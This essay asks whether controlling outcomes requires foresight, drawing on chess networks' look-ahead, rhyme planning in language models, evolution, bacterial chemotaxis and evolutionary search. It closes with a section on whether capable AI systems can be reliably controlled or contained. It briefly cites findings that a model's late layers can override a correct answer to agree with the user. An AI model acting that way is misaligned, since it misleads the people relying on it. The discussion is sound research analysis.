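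One component of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. One number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls this transfer. When Jenner and colleagues set it to zero, the odds of the correct first move fell by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

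*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that information about the fifth and seventh moves was also present, though it was faint for the seventh. The seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent, which chess players would call looking four moves ahead.

The earlier study followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favour either of two about equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which is what we would expect if it were comparing the two.

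But the size of these effects depended heavily on features of the position, such as whether the opponent recaptures on the square where the first piece landed and whether the line ends in checkmate. A search procedure would treat these cases alike. Cruz therefore leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The two may overlap, because a pattern that includes where the rook will land two turns from now already contains a prediction, even if the network can only make predictions of a few familiar kinds.

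### Playing well without a search

A network may need to look ahead very little if it can store enough good judgement. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million human games. They used Stockfish, a chess program that searches through sequences of moves and replies, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Producing these estimates, about 15 billion in total, would have taken one computer 8,864 days. They then trained a network to reproduce the estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest estimated chance of winning, without searching.

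The chess network plays well in positions it has never seen. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. In a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the thinking time it was given for the training data, was rated 2711. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 412 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% against them.

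Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the ratings of 2895 and 2299. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. People on Lichess mostly play other people, and programs mostly play other programs, so the two groups' ratings are hard to compare. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because none has been tested at the slow time limits of serious tournament play.

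The network also had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. When several moves all seem certain to win, its scores don't favour the quickest one, and it carries no plan over from the previous turn. It could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers consulted Stockfish when the network's best five moves all scored above 99%, and played Stockfish's choice if Stockfish agreed that those moves were winning. Search therefore contributed to the results in the positions where the network had to turn an advantage into a win.

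This network may not be a counterexample to the look-ahead reading. It predicts and compares the results of alternatives, but each prediction is a single number, with no intermediate positions. Stockfish did most of the looking ahead earlier, which makes this a clear case of the earlier-work reading in its strict form. Leela's network is a better counterexample in one respect, because it outputs moves directly and was about as strong in the same tournament, with a rating of 2292. But it also learned from the results of searches, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in it.

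Searching during play still helps a lot. When Leela searched 400 simulated continuations per move, its rating rose from 2292 to 2858. The rating of AlphaZero, an earlier program of the same type, rose from 1777 to 2470. Better network designs can make up some of this difference with little computation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched earlier networks of grandmaster strength with a thirtieth of the computation. Stored judgement can therefore sometimes be an adequate substitute for search. Their networks also recognise trapped pieces and fortresses (defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break down), which traditional search programs often misjudge.

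### Winning moves that the network discards

Even when a network does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer.

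The network still seemed to look ahead in these puzzles. The third move still affected the odds of the first, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. A separate output of the network estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

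In the puzzles where the network discarded the winning move, the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of cases, while the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety, which is sensible in most positions but bad in these. To test this, they altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

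When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on these positions, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average. Training on them would therefore have taught the network to play the winning move rather than play safe. The positions are probably so unusual that they never appeared in its training.

A larger Leela network has similar lapses. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where White can give checkmate at once. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on a defensive concern elsewhere on the board. Such failures are rare. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on 20,000 positions with a checkmate in one, and it missed about a dozen. Its accuracy falls steadily as the checkmate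 gets further away:

| Checkmate in | Turns, counting both sides | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 7 | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 9 | 58.0% |

The network has to find every move, so longer puzzles also give it more chances to go wrong. Still, the decline fits Cruz's finding that, in the smaller network, information about moves gets fainter the further ahead they are. A program that searches could follow the forced line to its end if it had enough time.

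These experiments rely heavily on puzzles, which test a different skill from winning games. Miłosz and colleagues trained the larger network further on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on puzzles it hadn't seen rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against its earlier version, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute this to the extra training using positions that someone had selected rather than ones the network reaches in its own play. A puzzle contains a winning move by design, while most positions in a game don't, and a player who always looks for a brilliant sacrifice will often lose pieces for nothing. Finding the consequences of moves in selected positions may help a network control the outcome of a game, but the network can get better at finding them while getting worse at controlling the outcome.

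### What probes and interventions can show

A successful probe shows that a network contains information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. For example, Cruz could read the opponent's likely replies from Leela's activations, but altering the squares where they land had little direct effect on the network's choice. A probe that predicts an agent's next steps also doesn't prove that the agent planned them. Someone could predict the thermostat's next action from its present reading because its rule is so regular. Researchers therefore need to compare probes on a trained network with probes on the raw input or an untrained network, as these studies did.

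Interventions are better evidence, because they show that changing the information changes the action. But adding numbers to a network's activations can put it in a state that would never occur naturally, and almost any damage may make it play worse, so the comparisons with random weights and unrelated squares matter. An intervention can also leave the action unchanged even though the network uses the information, for instance if two parts of the network do the same job and only one of them is altered.

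Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solved and in which look-ahead would be useful, and they say that it may not look ahead in ordinary positions. Their results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often. The forgotten puzzles show a further limit, since a researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 of them.

These experiments alter a network's representation of the future rather than the consequences of its actions, so none of them quite repeats what Adams and Dickinson did to their rats. The nearest equivalent in chess would be to announce a new rule for the knight. A search program could use the rule at once, but Leela's network has no input for it and would presumably keep predicting the old knight moves until further training corrected it. Cruz suggests testing such networks on chess with slightly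 different rules. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, a network could look ahead several moves within a game and still be as fixed as a thermostat when the rules change.

### Planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It might choose each token based only on the preceding text, or it might already have selected a later word. Rhyming verse tests this well because the last word of a line must both rhyme and make sense, and a writer who hasn't planned for it may not find a word that does both.

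In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". Normally it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word at the line break, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted other words as the planned ending across 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in about 70% of cases.

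This is good evidence that the model chose words in the middle of the line to suit an ending it had selected, and it is much the same kind of evidence as the altered routes in Sokoban. But the planning covers only a short stretch of text, and planning is unusually useful for writing rhymes.

Smaller models may not plan rhymes in advance. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They counted the model as planning only if it represented a future word in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. On the same rhyming task, the model improvised. When it wrote short computer programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems. So producing sensible text doesn't require this kind of planning, and results from one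 model may not apply to another.

Some claims about longer plans rest only on probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues showed that a probe can predict features of a whole answer, such as its length, before the model has written any of it. This may reflect a plan, but the length of a good answer can often be predicted from the question alone. It is hard to tell whether the probe is detecting a plan or information from the question without changing the supposed plan and checking whether the answer changes too.

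There is also some reason to expect that language models will not always act on what they have computed. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer can be read from a model's middle layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user override it in the late layers.

A language model can look ahead in the text it writes as well as internally. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, in which they can list several actions, predict what each would lead to, and choose between them. A model that chooses each word without planning ahead internally can still plan this way, much as a person who can't follow a sequence of chess moves in her head can work it out by moving the pieces on a spare board.

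## Evolution and cells: results without foresight

The rats and people in these experiments sometimes look ahead, but natural selection, which produced their brains, doesn't. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection from 1970, none of which involves prediction: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them.

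Small differences in reproduction are enough for natural selection to spread a variant. If one bacterium in a million carries a variant that gives it 1% more offspring than the others, half the population will carry it after about 1,400 generations. Once most of the population carries it, the next useful variant will usually arise in a bacterium that already has the first. Many such steps can add up to an eye or a wing, although no step happened for the sake of a later one.

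This account would be incomplete if useful mutations tended to arise when organisms needed them. Some process in the organism would then be identifying helpful changes in advance, and selection would only preserve them.

### Mutations that come before the need

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the cells die, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, asked whether contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant or those bacteria were already resistant. Testing the survivors can't answer this, because they and their offspring are resistant either way.

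How much the number of survivors varies between cultures shows where resistance comes from. If each bacterium has a small chance of becoming resistant when it meets the virus, similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number of survivors depends heavily on when those mutations occur. A mutant that arises eight divisions before the virus arrives leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that arises at the last division leaves only itself. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays little and occasionally pays a jackpot.

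Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures of *E. coli*, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, spread them on plates coated with virus, and counted the colonies that survived. In one experiment with 87 cultures, the mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria and the variance was 6,431. Four cultures had more than 200, and 29 had none. If the virus had caused the resistance, the chance that a given culture had none would have been $e^{-28.6}$, which is less than one in a trillion. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the counting method didn't cause the variation between cultures.

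The mutation rate can also be estimated from the cultures without survivors. If cultures have $m$ mutations on average, a fraction $e^{-m}$ of them should have none. Here a third had none, so $m$ is 1.1. Each culture had about 240 million bacteria, and Luria and Delbrück calculated a rate of about three mutations per billion divisions.

Luria and Delbrück were wise to claim this only for their own bacterium and virus. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, point out that the strain happened to lack a working CRISPR system. About half of bacteria have such systems, which can store fragments of a virus's DNA and pass the resulting resistance on to offspring. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the experiment doesn't rule out Lamarckian evolution, in which the environment causes heritable changes. The jackpots show that many mutations came before the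 virus, but a few changes caused by the virus would be hard to detect among so much variation.

Neither exception involves much foresight. CRISPR records a virus that has already attacked. Layton and Foster found in 2003 that starved *E. coli* increase the activity of an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, but this produces more mutations of every kind, including harmful ones.

### Keeping partial successes

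Richard Dawkins wrote a small program, described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), to show that complicated designs can arise without extraordinary luck even if mutations don't anticipate what is useful. Its target is the 28-character phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are $27^{28}$ possible phrases of that length, or about $10^{40}$. A computer that had typed ten million random phrases a second since the universe began would have tried fewer than $10^{25}$ of them.

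Dawkins's program starts with a random phrase, copies it repeatedly with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and starts again from that copy. In one run it reached the target in 43 generations. It is quick because it keeps partial matches, so it can find the phrase a few letters at a time. Similarly, a typist who was told when each letter was right would need 14 tries per letter on average, or 392 for the whole phrase.

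Dawkins acknowledged that the program has a serious flaw as a model of evolution. It contains the target phrase from the start, while evolution has no distant target. The program also keeps meaningless phrases like "MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL" because they resemble the target, but a bacterium gets no benefit from an enzyme that merely resembles a better one. In nature every intermediate has to be good enough to survive by itself, and the program doesn't test whether such intermediates exist. Dawkins later preferred programs that evolve spider webs and score each web only by how many flies it catches.

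### What undirected search costs

Natural selection gains information through deaths or lost offspring. Suppose a population of *E. coli* stays at a million bacteria and one of them has a useful mutation. Before its descendants replace all the others, selection has to remove about 14 million bacteria over the generations, and this number is nearly the same whether the advantage is 1% or 0.1%. An engineer who could predict which variant would work would need none of those deaths. J. B. S. Haldane discovered this kind of loss, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Motoo Kimura with showing that it equals the information gained, which here is $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits.

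Kimura also argued that a population that doubles and then loses half its members each generation can gain at most one bit of information per generation. The share of any one type can at most double each generation, so a type that starts as one in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to make up the whole population.

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex removes this limit, and he returned to the subject in "Why have Sex?", a chapter of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome has $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, it can gain on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits per generation.

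To see why, suppose $G$ is 10,000 and the bits start at random. Individuals have about 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40. Mixing the survivors' genomes then produces new variation, because one child can inherit good bits that arose in different families. This variation lets selection raise the average again.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this result. Worden's limit is $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation for a species with $N$ offspring per pair, whether or not it reproduces sexually, so 16 offspring per pair allow at most three bits. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, MacKay's estimate could be thousands of times higher. Worden's main objection is that fitness is more like a product of the good bits than a sum, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme doesn't work. The two also measure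 different things, since Worden counts information expressed in bodies and behaviour while MacKay counts good bits in the genome.

Worden is probably right about the parts of an eye, but goes too far in calling additive fitness irrelevant to every living species. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that many traits depend on a large number of genetic sites with small effects, which is closer to MacKay's model. They also prove a more general bound, which holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination. Information accumulates no faster than the population size times the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies. Selection accumulates the most information for a given cost when it acts weakly on many sites at once.

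### A step that took 31,000 generations

The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment shows how slow undirected search can be even when a large reward is close. His group has been growing twelve populations of *E. coli* since the 1980s, and *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports over 68,000 generations. The bacteria feed on glucose, but the liquid they grow in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

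*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a population in which bacteria that could use a little citrate evolved after about 31,000 generations. They already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, and a DNA rearrangement made it active when oxygen was present. By generation 33,000, some of the bacteria used citrate much better, and the population grew several times larger. When researchers restarted the experiment from frozen samples, whether citrate use evolved again depended on the population's earlier history.

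Critics doubted that the step was rare. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that bacteria given citrate as their only source of carbon evolved the ability to use it within 12 to 100 generations, through the same type of mutation. An earlier researcher had taken 14 days to obtain bacteria that could use citrate, compared with 15 years in Lenski's experiment.

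Both results can be right. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* agrees that weak citrate use can arise at any time. The mutation that causes it was slightly useful to the original bacteria, but bacteria with more helpful mutations displaced its carriers. In some later genomes it was harmful. Its carriers could last long enough to acquire a second mutation, which let them use citrate fully, only after other mutations had made the first one useful again and large improvements had become rarer. So bacteria evolve citrate use easily when they have nothing else to eat, but rarely when they have glucose. The critics' bacteria evolved it faster because an experimenter had chosen conditions that favoured the first mutation.

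Selection couldn't favor weak citrate users for what their descendants might become. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* states the general rule that most populations are likely to follow only paths without harmful intermediate steps. Biologists picture such a step as a valley between two hills.

A fitness valley can greatly slow adaptation. Suppose an adaptation requires two mutations, each of which occurs once per 100 million divisions. If the first reduces fitness by 1%, a population of a billion bacteria contains about 1,000 carriers at any time, and one of them acquires the second mutation about once in 100,000 generations. If the first instead raises fitness by 1%, it can spread to half the population in about 2,000 generations, after which the second arises among its carriers several times per generation.

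Populations sometimes cross fitness valleys because an individual happens to acquire both of the mutations needed, a less fit intermediate survives by chance in a small group, or the environment changes in a way that makes the intermediate useful. None of these involves foresight. By contrast, a chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate accepts the loss because she has predicted what follows.

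### How a bacterium finds food

Evolved systems can nevertheless control outcomes reliably, sometimes with very simple mechanisms. *E. coli* swim in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn them in a random direction. They can't steer, but they tumble less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs brings it 4 micrometres closer, about twice its own length.

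To notice a rise, the bacterium has to compare the present concentration with the recent past, whatever the general level of food. Receptors on its surface trigger tumbling, and food molecules that attach to them reduce their activity, $A$. One enzyme adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors at a roughly steady rate $r$, which makes them more active. Another removes the tags, but only from active receptors, at a rate $bA$. If $m$ is the number of tags, then

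$$m' = r - bA.$$

The number of tags stops changing only when $A = r/b$, whatever the concentration of food. After a sudden rise in food, the bacterium therefore tumbles less for a while and then returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis Through Integral Feedback Control*, Yi, Huang, Simon and Doyle (2000) recognised this as integral feedback, with $m$ in the role of the running total that kept the heated room at its target. They argued that a cell needs such feedback for its activity to return exactly to its earlier level even when the amounts of its proteins vary. In a 1999 experiment, Alon and colleagues had varied the amount of one enzyme up to fifty-fold, and the bacteria still returned to the tumbling rate they had before the change in food.

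The heated room's integral controller left a small error while a disturbance kept growing, and the bacterium depends on the same kind of error. As it swims towards food, the concentration keeps rising and the tags lag behind, so the activity stays below $r/b$ and the runs last longer.

The bacterium has a memory of a few seconds and can't predict where food is, or whether what it is approaching is food. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swim towards some chemicals they can't digest, much as the well-practised rats kept pressing a lever for spoiled pellets. Their rule works because chemicals that fit their receptors have usually been a good sign of food, and it didn't need a designer who knew this.

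### Whether evolution controls anything

It's less clear that evolution itself controls outcomes, because a controlled outcome has to be chosen. Evolution's results can be quite regular. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population in Lenski's experiment became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, and typical pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. But nothing chose fitness as a goal. Whatever reproduces best counts as fit, and selection can even favour variants that lead a whole population to extinction.

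Hledík and colleagues do treat selection as a form of control, in a mathematical sense. They compare the probability $\psi(u)$ of each outcome under selection with its probability $\varphi(u)$ without selection:

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

If selection fixes one of the four DNA letters at each of ten sites, $D$ is 20 bits, because chance alone would produce that sequence about once in a million times. $D$ measures how strongly selection steers a population. It can be high even if nothing chose the outcome, as it would be for a slope that makes balls roll to the bottom.

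Breeding removes the difficulty because the farmer chooses the result. A farmer who wants more eggs can breed from the best layers without knowing what any gene does. The farmer works by trial and needs to predict only that chicks will tend to take after their parents. This takes about as little foresight as knowing the sign of $k$ in the rubber-band rule.

Natural selection, treated as the controller, is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that control needs foresight. The bacterium is a better one because it doesn't look ahead. It also refutes the strict form of the earlier-work reading, since no one predicted anything when its machinery took shape.

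### What genomes carry from the past

A process that doesn't predict can still store information that is useful for prediction. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a population and has fitness $w_i$, its share in the next generation is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}.$$

Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form, with $w_i$ as the probability of the evidence under hypothesis $i$. The formula for the outcome pump, which discards failures by resetting time, also has this form. If half of a population has thick fur and a cold winter leaves those animals with three times as many offspring as the rest, thick fur rises to 75%. Someone who thought two hypotheses equally likely, then saw evidence three times as probable under the first, would likewise give the first hypothesis a probability of 75%.

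In *information geometry 8*, the mathematician John Baez compares a species to a scientist because both learn by making guesses that can be wrong. In *information geometry 16*, he shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals its variance in fitness, so a population of equally fit individuals learns nothing. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, similarly describes a flow of information from the environment to the genome. *E. coli* are hard to study in this way, so *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors. Selection strongly favoured genomes that held more information about their surroundings.

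This partly supports the information reading, since an observer who finds thick fur can infer cold winters. But the information is about past winters, and it is only useful while winters stay cold. The observer also can't infer from the mix of types in a population how a type that has never existed would do.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can nevertheless generalise to new conditions. An organism's development determines how random mutations in its DNA affect its body, and development evolves too. Suppose past environments sometimes favoured long legs and sometimes short ones, but always legs of equal length. Selection can then favour a developmental system in which one mutation changes all the legs together. If a new environment favours legs longer than any before, useful variants will be much more common than if each leg varied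 separately.

Watson and Szathmáry compare this to a neural network that learns which features go together and then handles new examples. Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea in simulations in 2017. Their evolved gene networks could produce useful patterns that selection had never favoured, and did so more often when the environment was noisy or selection penalised connections between genes. Similar noise and penalties help neural networks generalise. Generalisation works only if new environments share some structure with old ones, which is also true of forecasts based on experience.

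People's plans have the same limitation. Inventors extrapolate from past experience and are often wrong about which inventions will succeed. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph mainly for office dictation, and he opposed using it for music. Some critics of evolutionary theories of culture argue that culture can't evolve in a Darwinian way because human inventors have foresight and evolution is blind. One reply is that if inventors' foresight is this unreliable, selection among their inventions can still have a large effect on culture.

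The reply shows that foresight and selection are compatible, but not that an inventor's guesses are random. Boudry and Friederich regard a process as less typically Darwinian the more its variation is directed by intelligent agents. They argue that technology can change in large leaps because engineers have some idea of what a change will do.

### Replacing random variation with informed guesses

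Evolutionary computation lets researchers vary how much foresight goes into proposing new designs. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines a population of candidate designs and keeps those with the highest scores. The programmer chooses how to score the designs, so the algorithm has a target, but it can still get stuck when reaching a better design requires passing through lower-scoring ones.

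In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used simulated robots in a maze to show that a search can reach a target it ignores. The exit was close to several dead ends, so a successful robot had to start by moving away from it. When the algorithm favoured robots that finished nearest the exit, it solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which ignores the exit and favours robots that finish somewhere new, succeeded in 39. But novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, because the robots could find endless new places outside that didn't help them reach the exit.

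Another approach is to make better guesses. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on programmers' edits to propose changes to code. They put between one and five bugs into a short working program and counted how often a single proposal fixed them all. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, reaching zero at five. The language model's success rate fell little until the fifth bug. The model could make several coordinated changes at once, which crossing a valley requires.

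AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses such proposals on a larger scale. Language models receive earlier programs with their scores and suggest changes. An automatic evaluator then runs the new programs, and the system saves the promising ones for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. In DeepMind's tests, results were worse without the evolutionary loop, and also when the system used only a smaller language model. These tests didn't include random mutation, so they don't measure how much better the informed proposals work.

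Later systems have aimed to use fewer trials. Sakana AI reported in 2025 that its system ShinkaEvolve had found a record solution to a circle-packing problem after testing about 150 programs. That efficiency reflects the whole system, including how it chooses which earlier programs to build on.

The predictions in these systems come from language models. Those models got their abilities from training, which is another search that keeps what works. The predictions can often be wrong without doing harm, because the evaluator tests each program and discards the failures.

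## Whether a capable system can be designed and reliably controlled

The engineers who run AlphaEvolve can control what they get from it without predicting which programs it will find. People who build more general systems also try to control the effects their systems have in use. They can try to predict those effects from an understanding of how the systems work, or they can test the systems and correct whatever goes wrong.

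### Understanding a system or testing it

In *Search versus design*, Flint (2020) treats these as the results of two ways of engineering. In design, an engineer builds something from parts she understands and arranges them so that each has a simple, accurate description. For example, a programmer who uses a database knows that one command adds a row to a table and another retrieves it, and she can ignore what happens in the computer's memory. In search, an engineer specifies a score, and a program tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. Nothing in this process favours candidates that people can describe simply, so the winner usually has no simple, accurate description.

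Trained neural networks are products of search. Engineers design a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what the network does.

Flint imagines a network that has learned to sort lists of numbers and has passed every test. He still wouldn't trust it where one mistake could kill people, because there are always longer lists and larger numbers than the ones he tried. With an ordinary sorting program, he could check an argument that it sorts every list correctly. Similarly, in addition to testing, aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to explain how each part of a new aircraft works.

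If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million cases a day. This bound applies only if the cases resemble the tests.

For many purposes this is good enough, especially if other parts of the system can catch a failure. The contrast is also less sharp than Flint makes it. Natural selection produced organs and cells, so search can lead to separable parts. And a good design can be baffling without its documentation, as a radio would be to an eighteenth-century clockmaker.

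Researchers can also try to work out a description after training, as they did when they read the Sokoban network's plans from its memory. But a partial description can mislead, as the forgotten puzzles showed for Leela's chess network. Flint would prefer to automate design so that it could compete with search. A commenter on another online post, *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, grants that design has succeeded in other fields but says it is "being badly outperformed by search (in AI)". That is hard to dispute, since nobody knows how to use an understanding of the problem to write a program that tells cats from dogs as well as a trained network does.

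### Predicting the result without the moves

If a novice could predict every move of a strong chess program, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong. Someone who writes a program that plays better than any human therefore cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names this idea after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

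As we become more confident that a game-playing program is strong, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an online entry, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program searched through possible moves and replies, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. They based their prediction of the result on their understanding of the design. Someone who runs Leela's network without a search has to rely much more on its past games. Those games support the prediction that it will usually win, but they give less warning of the kinds of position in which the network discards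 a winning move.

Makers can control a system by predicting its results only if the prediction covers everything they care about. In chess it does, because the program can only make legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

A more general system has more options. Suppose someone puts a very capable household robot in charge of the heated room. She can be confident that the room will be at 70°F without knowing whether the robot will nail the windows shut. The man with the outcome pump had the same problem when he specified only his mother's distance from the building. The robot's owner can add to the specification or remove some of its options. Removing options is more dependable, since she doesn't have to think of every bad way to reach 70°F,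 but it also makes the robot less useful.

The makers of a system can control its outcomes without predicting its actions, but they need a justified belief about which results it will pursue and some limit on what else could happen along the way.

### Guarantees from a rough model

Control engineers have a precise way to get such a limit. They often can't predict exactly what a plant will do, because their model of it is rough, but they can guarantee that the controlled plant will settle down if they know how wrong the model might be. The loop is stable if

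$$|T(\omega)| \times |E(\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega.$$

$T$ is the loop's gain. In the heated room, it is how far the temperature would follow, according to the model, if someone swung the target up and down by one degree at frequency $\omega$. $E$ is the relative error of the model, or the difference between the real plant's response and the predicted one, as a fraction of the predicted one. (The guarantee assumes that the plant is linear and that the error doesn't add any instability of its own.)

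The condition is there because an error can cause further errors. If the room responds differently from the model, the temperature ends up slightly off. The controller reacts, and the room's response to that reaction also differs from the model's. If the product is 0.7, each trip around the loop leaves at most 0.7 of the previous deviation. At most 0.49 of the original deviation remains after two trips and 0.34 after three, so it dies away.

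The room's model was $x' = -x + u$, with time in hours, and the proportional controller was $u = -9x$. This gives

$$|T(\omega)| = \frac{9}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + 100}}.$$

For very slow swings, $T$ is 0.9, so the model can be wrong by up to $1/0.9$, or 111%. A heater twice as strong as the engineer thought gives an error of 100%, which is acceptable, but one that cools the room as strongly as it should heat it gives an error of 200%, which is too large.

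Suppose the engineer forgot that heat takes six minutes to reach the thermometer. The relative error from this delay is $2|\sin(0.05\,\omega)|$, which rises to 200% for fast swings. But the room hardly follows fast swings, so the product never exceeds 0.69. The engineer can therefore guarantee stability for any delay up to six minutes without knowing its exact length. With the stronger controller $u = -99x$, the product reaches 1.9 and the guarantee fails. In this case, the temperature would in fact swing more and more widely. The stronger controller holds the room closer to its target when the model is right, but it needs a much better model.

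Nobody has a comparable bound for a general AI agent. An engineer can put a bound on $E$ by measuring how the plant responds to oscillating inputs at different frequencies. A linear plant's response to any signal is the sum of its responses to such oscillations, so a modest number of measurements gives some information about its response to every possible input. An AI agent isn't linear, and changing one word of an instruction can change its whole plan, so its behaviour on a million instructions puts no firm limit on what it will do with the next one.

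There is also no agreed way to express the result as a number, as there is with a room's temperature. And a capable agent chooses its own actions, so it may end up in the very situations that its makers' model gets wrong. Researchers can prove limited guarantees for some networks, such as that an image classifier's answer won't change if every pixel changes by less than a certain amount. Such a guarantee covers only small changes to one picture, far less than everything a general agent might encounter.

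### What undecidability rules out

Some computer scientists have argued that it is impossible to guarantee control of a sufficiently capable system. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues considered a machine far more intelligent than any human, which could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They argued that strict containment would require simulating such a machine, and that this is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

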